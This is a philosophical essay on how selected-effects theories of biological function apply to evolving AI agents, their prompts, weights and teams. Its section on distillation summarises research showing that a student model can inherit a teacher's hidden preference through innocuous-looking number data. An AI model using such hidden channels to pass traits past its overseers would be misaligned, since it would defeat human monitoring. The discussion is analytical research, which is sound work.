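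Longer working may still have a function in the accuracy market. Working through the steps plausibly causes right answers, which prevent fines. If so, there was selection for longer working as a means to accuracy, whereas there could be no such selection for wrong answers in the token market. Ten runs may be too few to detect the effect. The control may also have been too strict. The neutral populations replaced two agents per round and the accuracy market only 0.74 on average, so the neutral prompts were rewritten more than twice as often. If rewriting lengthens the working, it would have done so more in the neutral runs than in the accuracy market. A neutral condition with the accuracy market's replacement rate would be a fairer comparison. A better test would be to give agents in the accuracy market different caps on answer length and see whether those with low caps go bankrupt more often.

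### What a neutral control can show

The neutral condition shows what would have happened to the same population without selection, which biologists can rarely observe so directly. If a trait becomes just as common when agents are removed and copied at random, there is no reason to attribute its spread to selection. A trait that rewriting introduces can still acquire a function later, if agents that lose it go bankrupt and agents that keep it do not, but the trait's being common is not evidence that this has happened.

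The neutral control cannot distinguish selection for a trait from selection of it. Final accuracy was 10 per cent in the token market and 67 per cent in the neutral condition, a highly significant difference. Selection caused the fall in accuracy, but to see that there was no selection for inaccuracy, we must either know the payment rule or run an experiment that varies accuracy and token use separately. In a real market the payment rule may be complicated or secret, and a neutral comparison alone could then easily lead someone to mistake a side effect for a function.

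The control also doesn't show which sentences in a prompt saved tokens. In eight of the ten token-market runs, but none of the neutral runs, every agent in the final population descended from a single founder. When one lineage takes over, any quirk of its founding prompt that survives rewriting ends up in every agent, whether or not it saved tokens. Some late prompts in the token market included the instruction to "respond as quickly as possible". Agents were not charged for time, so there was no selection for speed. The phrase may have helped by making answers shorter, in which case its function is brevity despite its wording, or it may have done nothing. Finding out would require deleting it from otherwise identical prompts and measuring the difference, as geneticists do when they knock out a gene. Pilgrim and colleagues compared whole populations and did not test single sentences in this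 way.

Christie, Brusse and colleagues complain in *Are biological traits explained by their 'selected effect' functions?* that the standard definitions hardly address how much selection a function requires. In a small population, a trait can spread even though it was much more likely to die out. If one of its effects slightly raised its chance of surviving, that effect counts as a function on Griffiths's definition, even though the trait is present overwhelmingly because of luck. Millikan and Neander seem to require more selection in their definitions, but they do not say how much.

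With only twenty agents in a population, chance could explain why any single sentence spread in a single run. It is unlikely to explain brevity, because in the last round each of the ten token-market populations used fewer tokens on average than any of the ten neutral ones.

Christie and colleagues argue more broadly that selected effects explain traits only in simple cases, and fail when the spread of a trait changes how useful it is. The token market is close to the simple case because a token cost one unit however many the other agents wrote, and the agents affected one another only through the ranking that decided which could become parents. Agents that traded with one another or undercut one another's prices would be a harder case for the theory.

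Pilgrim and colleagues acknowledge that their markets are artificial, and liken the design to an evolutionary algorithm with an economic fitness function. Evolutionary algorithms are a standard engineering method in which a program scores candidate solutions and copies the best ones with variations. One could therefore object that the experimenters were really the designers, though they never specified what a good prompt should say. They also used only one model, and adjusted the population size, the number of rounds and the rewriting instruction after a pilot run. The two markets differ in both the fine and the charge, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of either.

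The use of a single model matters more for the side effect than for the function. The argument that brevity is the function rests mainly on the payment rule, and should hold for any model whose token use depends on its prompt. The collapse in accuracy depends on a model that cannot multiply five-digit numbers without writing out the steps. A model that could do so might have evolved in the same market to omit the steps and still answer correctly.

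### How finely to state a function

Even for the silence instruction, it is not obvious which effect we should call its function. The instruction stops the agent from writing out its working, so the agent uses few tokens and therefore loses less money. This keeps the agent solvent for longer, which makes it more likely to leave copies. All of these effects help explain why the instruction is still there.

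Philosophers have argued about this mostly in connection with frogs. A leopard frog shoots out its tongue at any small dark thing that moves past it, which in its natural environment is often a fly. According to teleological theories of mental content, what a state of the frog's brain represents depends on what the state, or the mechanism behind it, was selected for. The dispute is over whether the mechanism was selected for detecting small dark moving things, flies, or food. Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, credits Neander with observing that these candidates form a series, in which the frog tracks small dark things in order to track flies, and flies in order to track food. The effects of the silence instruction form the same kind of series.

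One reply uses Sober's distinction to pick out a single step. If flies had not been food, the argument goes, frogs would have evolved to catch some other food, so the mechanism was selected for detecting food. Artiga (2011), in *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction*, reports that most defenders of teleological theories have relied on some version of this argument. He also recounts Goode and Griffiths's objection that it proves too much. If food had not enhanced the frogs' fitness, they would have evolved to catch whatever did. By this reasoning, every such mechanism detects "fitness-enhancing things", and every line in every evolved prompt has the function of leaving copies, so "Silence is mandatory" and "Double-check your calculations" would have the same function.

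Goode and Griffiths blamed the mistake on treating different levels of description as rivals. A polar bear's coat is warm and heavy, and Sober's test correctly shows selection for warmth and not for weight. But "keeping the bear warm" and "enhancing the bear's fitness" are not rival descriptions, because the coat enhanced the bear's fitness by keeping it warm. They concluded that a function can be described at several levels, depending on what one wants to explain, and called this "a genuine indeterminacy but a harmless one".

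Artiga rejects this diagnosis. Red and coloured really are at different levels, because nothing can be red without being coloured, and so there is no way to test which of the two mattered. A coat, however, can be warm without enhancing fitness, so here the test can be run. The same is true of the market, since an agent can use few tokens and still go bankrupt if wrong answers carry a fine. Artiga also objects that if the content of a frog's brain state depends on the interests of whoever is studying it, the theory has failed to explain representation in natural terms. (He doesn't think the original argument works either, because in his view it too misapplies Sober's distinction.)

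These are good objections to Goode and Griffiths's defense of a theory of mental content, but they are weaker against their claims about functions. Their conclusion about functions requires only that each step in the series actually led to the next, even if it didn't guarantee it, and this was true in the token market. The same steps occurred whichever one our interests may lead us to mention.

Another reply is to use a principle to choose one step in the series. Neander prefers the low end, where the frog detects small dark moving things, because a frog that snaps at a pellet is working exactly as it evolved to work. Papineau assigns each component the effect that it achieves on its own rather than together with other parts. Bergman finds difficulties with both proposals. Neander's reasoning seems to lead further down, to patterns of light on the retina, which nobody thinks the frog represents.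 Papineau says that the function of the frog's mechanism is to catch flying insects, but it is unclear why the function isn't to catch non-poisonous flying insects.

For software, describing a function at the low end is more useful for finding out what went wrong. Suppose the operator doubles the price of tokens. An agent that writes 160 tokens now loses 220 units per round instead of 60 and goes bankrupt in the fifth round. If the function of the silence instruction is to keep the agent solvent, the instruction is now failing, though it hasn't changed. If its function is to keep answers short, it works as well as before, and only the price of tokens has changed.

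Bergman thinks the indeterminacy is real and that we should accept it. He compares it to vagueness, which most philosophers accept as a feature of language without concluding that vague words mean nothing. He also points out that experts disagree about what the right answer about the frog is, as well as how to reach it, and he thinks the best explanation is that there is no single right answer. Dennett also holds that functions can be indeterminate. Indeterminacy is harder to accept for beliefs, which we expect to be about something in particular, than for a line in a system prompt. An engineer checking whether the silence instruction still works can count tokens, and someone predicting which prompts will spread can look at the agents' balances. They are looking at different steps in the same series, which does not include giving wrong answers.

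## What must be copied for a trait to acquire a function

The instruction "Silence is mandatory" has the function of saving tokens only if a rewritten prompt counts as a copy of its parent. On Millikan's account, it can count as a copy even when the wording differs, because copying requires only a lawful causal link between some properties of the two prompts. In the token market of Pilgrim and colleagues, parents that told agents to be silent tended to have offspring that did too, so the instruction was inherited even when its wording changed.

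A prompt is only one of the things an AI agent can inherit:

| What passes on | What the new agent inherits | Where new variants come from |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt, with or without tool code | Instructions and routines, often reworded | A language model or a person rewriting them |
| Weight file | Every number in the model | Nowhere, unless a program alters the file |
| Memory store | Notes that earlier agents made | New experience and edits to old notes |
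| Weights plus fine-tuning | The parent's weights as a starting point | Further training on other data |
| Outputs, through distillation | Part of the parent's behaviour | Whatever the new model fails to learn or learns wrongly |

### Prompts and memories

How much of a prompt survives rewriting depends largely on which model rewrites it. In *What Survives Self-Evolution*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) put agent harnesses through repeated rewriting and scoring. Some models reproduced the tool code almost word for word, while others deleted long passages. The scoring protected useful passages only if the system tested each new version on enough tasks before accepting it. With only a few trials, useful passages disappeared about as often as expected from the rewriter's habits alone. A line can therefore last for many generations just because the rewriter tends to leave such lines alone, in which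 case it has no selected-effects function.

The nearest evidence about memories concerns formulas rather than agents. *Lineage-Aware Search Control for LLM-Based Evolutionary Factor Mining* (2026) describes a system that evolves formulas for predicting share returns. The system records what happened along each lineage and uses these records to guide later changes. Removing the records made the formulas worse, so the records had a causal-role function. To also have a selected-effects function, a record would have to be a copy of earlier records that helped their lineages do better than others. A note that an agent wrote this morning and no other agent has inherited cannot meet this condition, however useful it is.

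### Fine-tuning and distillation

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new data. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) represents repeated fine-tuning as a tree, in which every model except the original starts from the weights of exactly one parent. Such trees can be large. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analyses 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a public repository, and describes one IBM model with 146 descendants over five generations, including some compressed or otherwise adapted versions.

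They found that models in the same family resemble one another more than random pairs do, as one would expect if traits pass from parent to child. But two models fine-tuned from the same parent were, on average, more alike than parent and child. Random copying errors would have the opposite effect, since each child would depart from the parent in its own way. Laufer and colleagues infer that the changes have a direction. For example, fine-tuned models tend to list fewer languages than their parents and to keep English. (The comparison uses the models' published descriptions and not their weights, so it may partly reflect how developers fill in forms.)

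A trait that siblings share and their parent lacks is not inherited. If ten developers each restrict a copy of a model to English, the restriction appears ten times without anyone having copied it. On the selected-effects theory, it has no function in any of the ten. It could acquire one later if the restriction causes some of these models to have descendants. A family tree shows which model came from which, but not why some lineages grew and others ended. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) accordingly derives results about competition between model lineages only under explicit assumptions about heredity, variation and selection.

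In distillation, a new model, the student, learns to imitate the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) showed in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* that the student can also inherit traits not visible in those outputs. They instructed a teacher to prefer owls, had it generate sequences of numbers, and trained a student on the numbers. The student then named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent. The preference transferred only if both models had started from the same or a closely matched base model. Putting the same numbers into a model's prompt, without training, had no such effect.

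Cloud and colleagues also proved that when the two models start out identical, a sufficiently small training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher. Millikan's account of copying requires a law of this kind, so the student's preference can count as a copy of the teacher's. The student's preference still has no function, because no effect of the preference explains why it was passed on. The researchers would have trained the student on those numbers whatever the preference did.

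*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists whether traits persist through repeated distillation as an open question. Hintze measured the losses over a single generation, using a small commercial-style language model as the teacher. After training on two billion tokens of the teacher's output, the student recovered only about a third of the teacher's advantage over guessing on standard tests. It was more likely to retain the facts for which the teacher's confidence was highest. When copying loses this much, only strong selection can keep a trait in a lineage.

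### What exact copying leaves for selection to do

A population of exactly copied weight files gets no new variants, but selection can still sort the ones it already has. Suppose that one agent in a hundred runs on model A and the rest on model B, and that A's agents leave two exact copies for every one that B's agents leave. After *n* rounds, the ratio of A to B is

2ⁿ : 99.

After ten rounds, 91 per cent of the agents run on A. If A spread because it answers questions correctly, its ability to do so has acquired a function, although neither file has changed. The process ends when B disappears, and the population will never contain anything better than A unless a file changes.

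Exact copying also raises a puzzle about what selection explains. Matthen illustrates it with tigers in *Millikan's Historical Kinds*. Suppose some tigers were once striped and others unstriped, and the unstriped ones starved because their prey saw them coming. Selection explains why most tigers are now striped, but according to Sober, it does not explain why a particular tiger, Benji, is striped. Benji has stripes because his parents did, and the deaths of unstriped tigers made no difference to that. Likewise, each copy of A is accurate because the file it came from was accurate, so it may seem that selection cannot give a function to the accuracy of any particular copy.

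Millikan's definition avoids this conclusion because it depends on why the item exists rather than why it has its properties. If earlier copies of A had answered wrongly and failed, nobody would have made this copy. Matthen makes a related point against Sober, arguing that conditions in a population influence which individuals are born.

### A population that evolved to copy itself

The best evidence about how functions arise under imperfect copying comes from Hintze. In these experiments, each model wrote the text from which its offspring would learn, and its errors were the mutations. A population of 100 very small models competed over 16 generations. Every model had the same amount of compute, which it used first for its own training and then for its offspring. A model that needed less compute for training could produce more offspring, and one that copied its text accurately had more offspring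 that worked. The next generation was drawn at random from the pooled offspring. There was no separate fitness score, so a trait could spread only by affecting how many working descendants a model left.

The ancestor was deliberately made a poor copier, and only about 5.5 per cent of its offspring were exact copies. By the last generation the figure was 92 per cent. All 88 working models in that generation had inherited the same two mutations, each of which altered training settings. The first model with one of these mutations had 21 offspring, of which 12 were exact copies, compared with 2 out of 24 for the ancestor. The other mutation arose a generation later in the same line and raised the figure to 21 out of 25.

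Neither mutation had a function when it first appeared. The carriers then left more working offspring because they copied more accurately, so the altered settings acquired the function of making accurate copies. Chance may have helped the mutations spread, since there was only one population and no neutral control, 39 models lost their offspring to a computer fault at the start, and at most 12 models worked in each of generations 1 to 3. But the copying rates of the first carriers show how the mutations could have caused their own spread, so the argument doesn't depend only on the fact that they spread.

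An earlier run shows why a trait has to be passed on as well as favoured. In that run, Hintze chose parents in proportion to how fast they replicated. One mutant was extremely fast because it hardly trained at all, and in generation 17 it filled 99 of the 100 places for parents. But a model that has barely learned its text can't pass the text on, so the mutant's offspring could not replicate, and the population died out in the next generation. The mutant's way of being fast therefore never acquired a function.

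The accurate copying that evolved in the main run reduces the supply of new variants. Most mutations were harmful, so models that made fewer of them left more working descendants. In separate experiments, models passed on their weights directly, with small random alterations at each copying. At the highest mutation rate most populations died out, but twelve survived because the same kind of change arose independently in each and stopped the alterations. This change spread because none of its carriers' offspring suffered a lethal mutation, so preventing such mutations is its function. As long as it performs that function, no other trait can evolve in the population. Making exact copies unable to reproduce did not help, since all 80 populations that Hintze ran under that rule died out.

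### What happened to the parts that were not selected

Hintze also followed three single lineages for longer. In each, one model at a time produced several offspring, and the best of those tested became the next parent, even if it was worse than its own parent. Selection therefore took place among siblings, by a criterion the experimenter chose.

One lineage carried a controller, a table of responses for a simple game in which an agent must catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. The agent has a blind spot, so it must remember what it has seen to tell small blocks from large ones. Selection depended only on the game score, except that the next parent also had to be able to produce a working offspring. The controller started at 0.475, about what a random one scores, and reached a perfect score at step 107. With its memory switched off, the final controller scored only 0.5. The controller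 acquired the function of catching and avoiding blocks, and the entries that use the memory acquired the function of keeping track of what the agent had seen.

In the lineage with a short story, by contrast, the models copied the story but never used it, and selection favoured only efficient and accurate copying. Over 300 steps, the story lost its title, many words became garbled, and its meaning moved steadily away from the original. The story's content never had a selected-effects function, so the garbling is not a malfunction. However, two deletions cut the story from 2,141 bytes to 1,282, so every later copy took fewer resources to make. If the deletions helped their carriers outcompete their siblings, then the story's shortness did acquire a function.

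A third lineage carried 100 facts as questions and answers, and answering them brought no advantage. After 300 steps, 26 of the facts had mutated, mostly in the wording of the question, and the model still answered 84 questions correctly. The ability survived because the copying was fairly reliable and 300 steps were too few to destroy it, not because of past correct answers. Selection therefore gave the facts no purpose, though the experimenter may have given them one by putting them there. Someone who tested only the final model might well miss this and conclude that the model is for answering questions.

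Parts of the copying machinery drifted too. In the controller lineage, a mutation at step 2 doubled the computation needed to make a copy, which did not matter because the selection criterion did not include computation. At step 97, a mutation damaged the routine that introduced variation into the controller, leaving it unable to write three of the twelve letters in which controllers are written. The ability to copy was still under selection, since a model without working offspring could not become the next parent, so the machinery as a whole acquired the function of copying. Copying with little computation had no function in this lineage. The damaged routine is harder to classify. It had supplied the variants that made the controller's improvement possible, which is a causal role, but no rival lacked it. If a selected-effects function requires rivals without the trait, as Millikan's does,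 the routine had no such function even before it was damaged.

None of these parts clearly lost a function, because the ones that decayed had not been selected for what they did. The controller could lose its function if the lineage continued without the game score. Its entries would then presumably decay, as the story did, and on versions of the theory that require recent usefulness, the controller would lose its function as an emu's wings lost theirs.

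In the single lineages, Hintze picked the controller's standard of success. Nobody scored the models in the population for copying accurately, though Hintze also chose the population's computing budget and prices.

### When the source of variation has foresight

The changes to the controller were blind, meaning that a change was no more likely to occur because it would help. An ordinary program that altered controllers at random improved them about as fast in 30 simulated lineages, so the improvement came from sorting the changes. A large language model's changes to a prompt are not blind, because the model has learned from a great deal of text what makes instructions work, and it may write a good line on the first attempt. One could object that the line is there because of the model's skill, and that selection only kept it.

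If functions explain why traits persist and not how they arose, a clever first draft can acquire a function just as a lucky mutation can. But foresight can also make a trait more common without any selection, and the Price equation, a standard result in evolutionary theory, separates the two contributions:

Δz̄ = Cov(*w*, *z*)/w̄ + E(*w*Δ*z*)/w̄

Here *z* measures a trait in an agent, *w* is the number of copies the agent leaves, Δ*z* is the average difference between the agent and its copies, and a bar marks the population average. The covariance term is the change due to selection, and the other term is the change due to copying.

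Suppose that half the agents have a certain line in their prompts. Agents with the line leave an average of 1.2 copies and the others leave 0.8, so selection alone would raise the line's share from 50 to 60 per cent. If the rewriter also adds the line to a quarter of the copies whose parents lacked it, the share rises to 70 per cent, and selection and rewriting have contributed equally. If the rewriter adds it to all of those copies, the share rises to 100 per cent. Selection then accounts for only a fifth of the rise, and in the next round it has no variation to act on.

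Several experiments suggest that informed variation makes a large difference. *EvoMO-SR* (2026), which evolves equations to fit data using changes proposed by a language model, got worse results when random changes replaced the model's. In *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026), an agent that ran experiments on a candidate program between official evaluations produced better programs than an otherwise identical system that could not experiment. Both systems still scored their candidates, so these comparisons show that better variants lead to better results, but not that the results would have been as good without selection.

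There is also evidence that some of what looks like foresight is habit. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) notes that researchers have repeatedly observed language models pushing the programs they rewrite towards particular structures. *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent* (2026), which evolves neural network designs, found that giving the language model a smaller role in planning the changes slowed progress at first but led to larger gains later. The paper's explanation is that the model's prior preferences no longer confined the search. A rewriter with such preferences may keep restoring a familiar phrase whether or not the phrase has ever helped.

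A trait introduced by foresight may already have a function, depending on how the foresight worked. Predicting that a line will save tokens does not satisfy Millikan's definition, because no line has saved any yet, but a trial can satisfy it. If an agent runs two versions of a program and copies the one that works, the copies exist because an earlier version worked. The experiments that Peng and colleagues describe may therefore include some selection before the official evaluation.

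The hardest case is an agent that modifies its own successor. Hintze discusses, but does not test, a model that copies its weights and fine-tunes the copy, and suggests that this might be called "Lamarckian self-modification" instead of Darwinian evolution, because the successor inherits what its parent acquired. An agent could also modify its successor's prompt. Suppose an agent that is running out of money adds "Answer in one word" to that prompt. In that successor, the line is there because of what the parent expected, and any function it has must come from the parent's aim, if the agent has aims. If successors with the line then stay solvent while others go bankrupt, and they pass the line on, it also acquires a selected-effects function.

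But if every agent sees the same need and writes the line anew, every successor has it and none inherits it from a lineage that had already succeeded. The theory then assigns the line no selected-effects function, however well it works. Most real cases will fall between copying and independent rewriting. A neutral control, in which agents keep revising their successors but chance decides which agents disappear, could help to sort them.

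## Persistence without copying, and functions of whole collectives

Many AI agents are never copied. They run for months while their operators shut others down, and they may last because they do something better than the others. Millikan's definition gives such agents no direct proper functions, since it requires an item to be a copy of earlier items. Garson thinks this requirement is arbitrary.

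### Synapses that stay

Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, proposed that a trait's function is whatever it does that helped its bearers either leave more offspring than other members of their population or outlast them. He calls outlasting others because of a trait "differential retention" or "differential persistence".

Garson's main examples come from the brain. Synapses, the connections between nerve cells, have no offspring, but the brain keeps some and eliminates others depending on their activity. *Populations of Neurons and Rocks?* (Roloff 2023) discusses a case that Garson adapted from earlier work on octopuses. A neuron that fires when the octopus sees a crab has two synapses, one leading to attack and the other to retreat. At first they are equally strong, so the octopus is as likely to attack as to retreat. It attacks, the crab hurts it, and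 the pain triggers a mechanism that inhibits the attack synapse. From then on the octopus will probably retreat from crabs. The retreat synapse kept its influence because it causes retreat, so on Garson's theory causing retreat is its function. If the crab had been an easy meal, the attack synapse would have kept its influence instead.

Garson argues that the reasons for accepting the traditional theory support his version equally well. The traditional theory explains why a trait is there, separates functions from lucky effects and allows for malfunction. His version does the same for the synapse. We can explain why the synapse is still there by citing the retreat it caused, and if it stops transmitting, it has malfunctioned. The copying requirement adds nothing to these explanations, so he drops it.

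One can also account for the synapse without dropping the requirement. Garson reports Brandon Conley's suggestion that the synapse has a derived proper function, which comes from the mechanism that prunes synapses. Animals inherited that mechanism because it produced useful connections. This account works for brains, but it requires a sorting mechanism with a selective history, and a company that cancels its worst software each quarter may not have such a mechanism.

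Roloff grants that we can sort traits into types without copying, but concludes that functions acquired by persistence are at best marginal, because they explain less. The pumping of ancestral hearts helps explain why there are new hearts at all, whereas the retreat synapse existed before it had done anything, so its success explains only why it was not lost. But that still explains why the trait is there now, which is what Garson requires of a function.

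### Rocks and clay crystals

Without the copying requirement, the theory may assign too many functions. Hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones because they are hard, yet nobody thinks a rock has malfunctioned when it wears away. Garson can't dismiss the example as just a clash with intuition, because he wants his definition to follow the main features of biological usage, and biologists do not say that rocks have proper functions.

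Garson's original reply was that selection takes place in a population, whose members affect one another's chances of lasting or reproducing, whereas one rock's erosion makes no difference to another's. Neander then pointed out that when waves hit a pile of rocks, the harder ones wear down the softer. Garson answered that each rock touches only its neighbours, while the members of a population interact with many others. His critics then imagined the rocks in a tumbler or crashing down a mountain, and Bourrat (2021), in *Function, persistence, and selection*, imagined rocks small enough for every wave to lift and mix. By Garson's criterion, the small rocks would be a population but a pile of larger ones would not.

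Peter Schulte suggested that the rocks lack competition. A fast mouse that reaches a food pellet before a slow one harms the slow mouse by the same act that feeds it. A hard rock gains nothing by grinding down a soft one, and wears itself down in the process. Garson accepts most of this, but notes that an animal that fouls a pool while drinking from it also harms others by doing what keeps it alive, and this isn't competition. His test is therefore whether individuals affect one another through a shared resource, and he counts cooperation over it as well as competition. In his 2024 version, a population consists of individuals of the same type that affect one another's prospects because each one's use of a common resource affects the others' ability to use it.

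This excludes the rocks, even in a tumbler, because they do not live on anything. But it also seems to exclude Lewontin's two strains of bacteria in an excess of nutrient broth. Suppose a mutation makes one strain divide faster. Its descendants multiply because of the mutation, so dividing faster has a function on Millikan's definition. It has none on Garson's, since neither strain affects the other's access to food. Yet Garson says his theory assigns a function wherever the traditional theory does. He could reply that broth never stays in excess for long. But then the trait would acquire a function only once food ran short, although the shortage isn't needed to explain why the trait spread.

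Clay crystals raise the opposite problem. A growing crystal can repeat the irregularities of its older layers, and when it splits, the pieces can continue the pattern. *Can Biological Teleology Be Naturalized?* (Bedau 1991) used such crystals as a counterexample to theories that base functions on natural selection. In Nguyen's summary in *A Functional Naturalism*, the crystals undergo natural selection in a lifeless world where nothing has a function. Garson points out that these crystals multiply, so his opponents can't exclude them by requiring copying. But his own condition may not exclude them either, because crystals growing in the same solution take up dissolved minerals that others could have used, and those minerals look like a common resource.

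Nguyen mentions another possible reply, that only parts of living things have functions. This would exclude rocks and crystals, but it would also exclude AI agents regardless of their history, and the theory would no longer explain functions by selection alone.

Bourrat instead accepts that the hardness of rocks has the function of resisting erosion, but calls this function weak and uninteresting. The interesting cases are those where improvements accumulate. When organisms multiply, a helpful mutation spreads to many bearers, any of which may have the next helpful mutation. An improved thing that merely lasts remains a single thing, while the collection around it shrinks. Bourrat suggests measuring how much adaptation selection has produced, perhaps with the Price equation, and treating functions as stronger or weaker accordingly. A rock that wears away would then be malfunctioning very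 slightly, which is hard to believe, but the theory would no longer need a definition of "population" that correctly classifies every collection of rocks.

### Agents that stay in use

Suppose a company runs ten customer-service agents from one budget. Ten contractors wrote them separately, so none is a copy of another. Five look up a customer's order before answering, and five answer immediately. Each quarter the company shuts down the agents that draw the most complaints. After a year, four of the agents that look up orders and one of the others are still running. The share that look up orders has risen from 50 to 80 per cent, although their number has fallen from five to four.

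If looking up orders prevented complaints, that helps explain why these agents are still running. On Garson's theory, looking up orders then has the function of preventing complaints, because the agents depended on the same money. On Millikan's theory, it has no direct proper function.

Now suppose each agent works for a different shop, which pays for it separately and drops it after too many complaints. The same five agents could survive for the same reasons. But none of them uses money that another could have had, so on Garson's amended definition looking up orders has no function. It is hard to see why the function of a line in one agent's prompt should depend on whether other agents share its budget. Bourrat's approach gives the line a weak function in both cases.

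Persistence alone is not enough to give a trait a function on any version of the theory. An agent may still be running because nobody remembered to switch it off, in which case none of its traits explains its survival. But if the forgotten agents are the ones that cost the least to run, there was selection for low cost, and the quality of their answers may not have contributed to their survival.

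Sorting a fixed set of agents also can't produce anything that wasn't there at the start. Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, compares such sorting to pouring gravel through a series of ever finer sieves, which gives the same result as using the finest one alone. But Arthur argues that cumulative selection needs neither copying nor a population. A single lock with 23 wheels, each showing one of 26 letters, illustrates this. At one random guess per second, finding a particular phrase would take about 10²⁵ years. If each wheel stays put once it shows the correct letter, even finding the letters in order takes about ten minutes. Arthur's conditions are that a thing's features vary randomly, some of its states last longer than others, and variation is not so fast that it destroys what the thing has already gained.

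The closest parallel in software to the octopus's synapse is a note in the memory of an agent that stays in use while its memory changes, although a language model's changes to its notes are not random. Suppose the memory has room for fifty notes, and the software deletes those that have helped least to make space for new ones. A note that a supplier closes on Fridays has stayed there for months because it prevented failed deliveries. The notes compete for limited room, as Garson's amended definition requires, so preventing failed deliveries is the note's function.

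The difference between lasting and being copied is less sharp for software than for synapses. Bourrat observes that an organism that survives and leaves two offspring is numerically equivalent to one that leaves three and dies, if one of the three is just like its parent. Software often persists in the second way, through copies. If it loads its notes at the start of each task and saves them again at the end, today's notes are copies of yesterday's, and they exist partly because yesterday's notes worked. They might therefore also meet Millikan's definition. A system prompt that the software always loads from the same unchanged file is a less clear case, because each loaded text is a copy of the file, not of the text that did the earlier work.

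### Sharers and hoarders

Operators often run agents in teams, and a trait can spread because it helps the team while putting its bearer at a disadvantage within the team. Suppose that sharers pass on what they find to their teammates, while hoarders use what others find and keep their own findings to themselves. Two teams of ten agents leave the following numbers of copies:

| | Sharers and hoarders | Copies of each | Proportion of sharers |
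|---|---|---|---|
| Team 1 | 8 and 2 | 16 and 6 | 80% to 73% |
| Team 2 | 2 and 8 | 1 and 8 | 20% to 11% |
| Both teams | 10 and 10 | 17 and 14 | 50% to 55% |

In team 1, a sharer leaves an average of two copies and a hoarder three. In team 2, a sharer leaves an average of half a copy and a hoarder one. Hoarders leave more copies than sharers in both teams, so the proportion of sharers falls within each team. The proportion across both teams still rises, because most sharers are in team 1, where agents leave more copies.

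The Price equation separates the two effects if we apply it to teams instead of agents. Team 1 leaves 2.2 copies per member and team 2 leaves 0.9, for an average of 1.55. The difference between the teams contributes

(0.65 × 0.30) / 1.55 ≈ 0.13,

where 0.65 is each team's distance from the average number of copies and 0.30 its distance from the average proportion of sharers. Competition within the teams contributes about −0.08. The net change is a rise of about five percentage points.

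If team 1 did well because its agents shared, then sharing has the function of supplying teammates with useful findings. Present sharers exist partly because earlier sharers supplied one another. This function belongs to a trait of individual agents, even though the trait reduces how often they are copied relative to their teammates. Bourrat gives a similar example from biology, a worker bee's stinger, which has the function of defending the hive although it does not generally increase the number of the worker's own offspring.

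Hoarding also has a function, because keeping its findings to itself gives a hoarder an advantage over its teammates, which helps explain why there are still so many hoarders. A trait does not have to be common or increasing to have a function. Garson mentions the ruff, a bird in which about one male in a hundred mimics a female, and holds that the features of these males have functions. He also accepts that selection at different levels can produce conflicting functions. For example, selection among individuals may favour sexual aggression in water striders while selection among groups opposes it.

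The figures in the table count copies of agents, so they don't show that team 1 or its makeup has a function. If the operator pools the 31 copies and divides them into new teams, no new team inherits the makeup of team 1. If the copies stay where they are, team 1 grows to 22 agents and team 2 shrinks to nine, but both teams persist and neither has produced another team.

The rise in sharing may also be brief. If the teams stay separate and each kind of agent keeps leaving copies at the same rate as before, the overall proportion of sharers is 55 per cent after one round, then 56, 51 and 43 per cent after the next three. Team 1 soon makes up nearly the whole population, and the proportion of hoarders inside it keeps rising. For sharing to last, something has to keep bringing sharers together, such as large teams splitting into small ones, some of which happen to contain few hoarders.

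Random regrouping can do this only if the groups are small. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), Willis, Zhao and colleagues told three language models to be either selfish or collective and had them write strategies for games in which individual and group interests conflict. In one game, an agent can keep one unit or contribute it to a fund, which doubles every contribution and divides the total equally among all the players. Each agent ends up with two units if everyone contributes and one if nobody does. But a contributor gets back only half a unit from its own contribution in a group of four, and about 0.03 of a unit in a group of 64.

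Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users whose agents played in randomly formed groups. After each round, users compared results with a random peer and tended to copy the peer's model and attitude if the peer had earned more. In the larger groups, the population moved towards mostly selfish agents and poor results for everyone. One likely reason is that each contribution brings a smaller return in a larger group. Another is that large random groups differ too little from one another to offset the advantage of selfish agents within them. If half the agents are collective, the proportion of collective agents typically varies by about 25 percentage points between groups of four, but only by about 6 between groups of 64.

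In this simulation, the instruction to be selfish can acquire the function of earning more for its user, because users copied it from more successful peers. A strategy cannot acquire a function in this way, because users did not copy strategies. The groups cannot acquire functions either, because they lasted only one game.

### What a team's own function would require

Some traits belong to a team and to none of its members. If one agent drafts answers and another checks them, no single agent has this division of labour. On the selected-effects theory, such a trait has a function only if

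- there are several teams, and they differ in the trait,
- some teams last longer than others as units, or leave more copies of themselves as units, and
- the trait causes this difference.

Suppose a company runs thirty teams from one budget, half of them with a checker, and each month it disbands the teams that make the most mistakes. If the teams with checkers last longer because the checkers catch errors, then on Garson's theory the division of labour has the function of catching errors. On Millikan's theory, it has a direct proper function only if the company also sets up new teams as copies of successful old ones.

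To test whether the division of labour caused the teams' success, one could assign the same agents to teams without it. If they do just as well there, the original teams succeeded because they had good members, and the division of labour persisted with them without contributing to their success. One should also rule out chance, because with only two teams, as in the example of the sharers, one team's success is weak evidence about any of its traits.

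The requirement that teams last or reproduce as units is easy to overlook. Dussault and Bouchard (2025), in *Generalized Selected Effects Functions and Ecology*, examine it for ecosystems. Over geological time, forests of flowering plants displaced forests dominated by conifers and their relatives. Dussault and Bouchard think it an open question whether the newer kind of ecosystem outlasted the older or individual species replaced others one at a time, each responding to its own opportunities. If the replacement was piecemeal, two whole ecosystems never competed for the same space, and Dussault and Bouchard argue that such a case would not meet Garson's conditions.

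If an operator replaces the weakest agent in a team every month, the team may do much better work after a year and contain none of its original members. Selection has taken place among agents for places in the team, not among teams. Even if the division of labour survives all these replacements, its survival alone doesn't show that it has a function, because there were no competing teams that lacked it and did worse.

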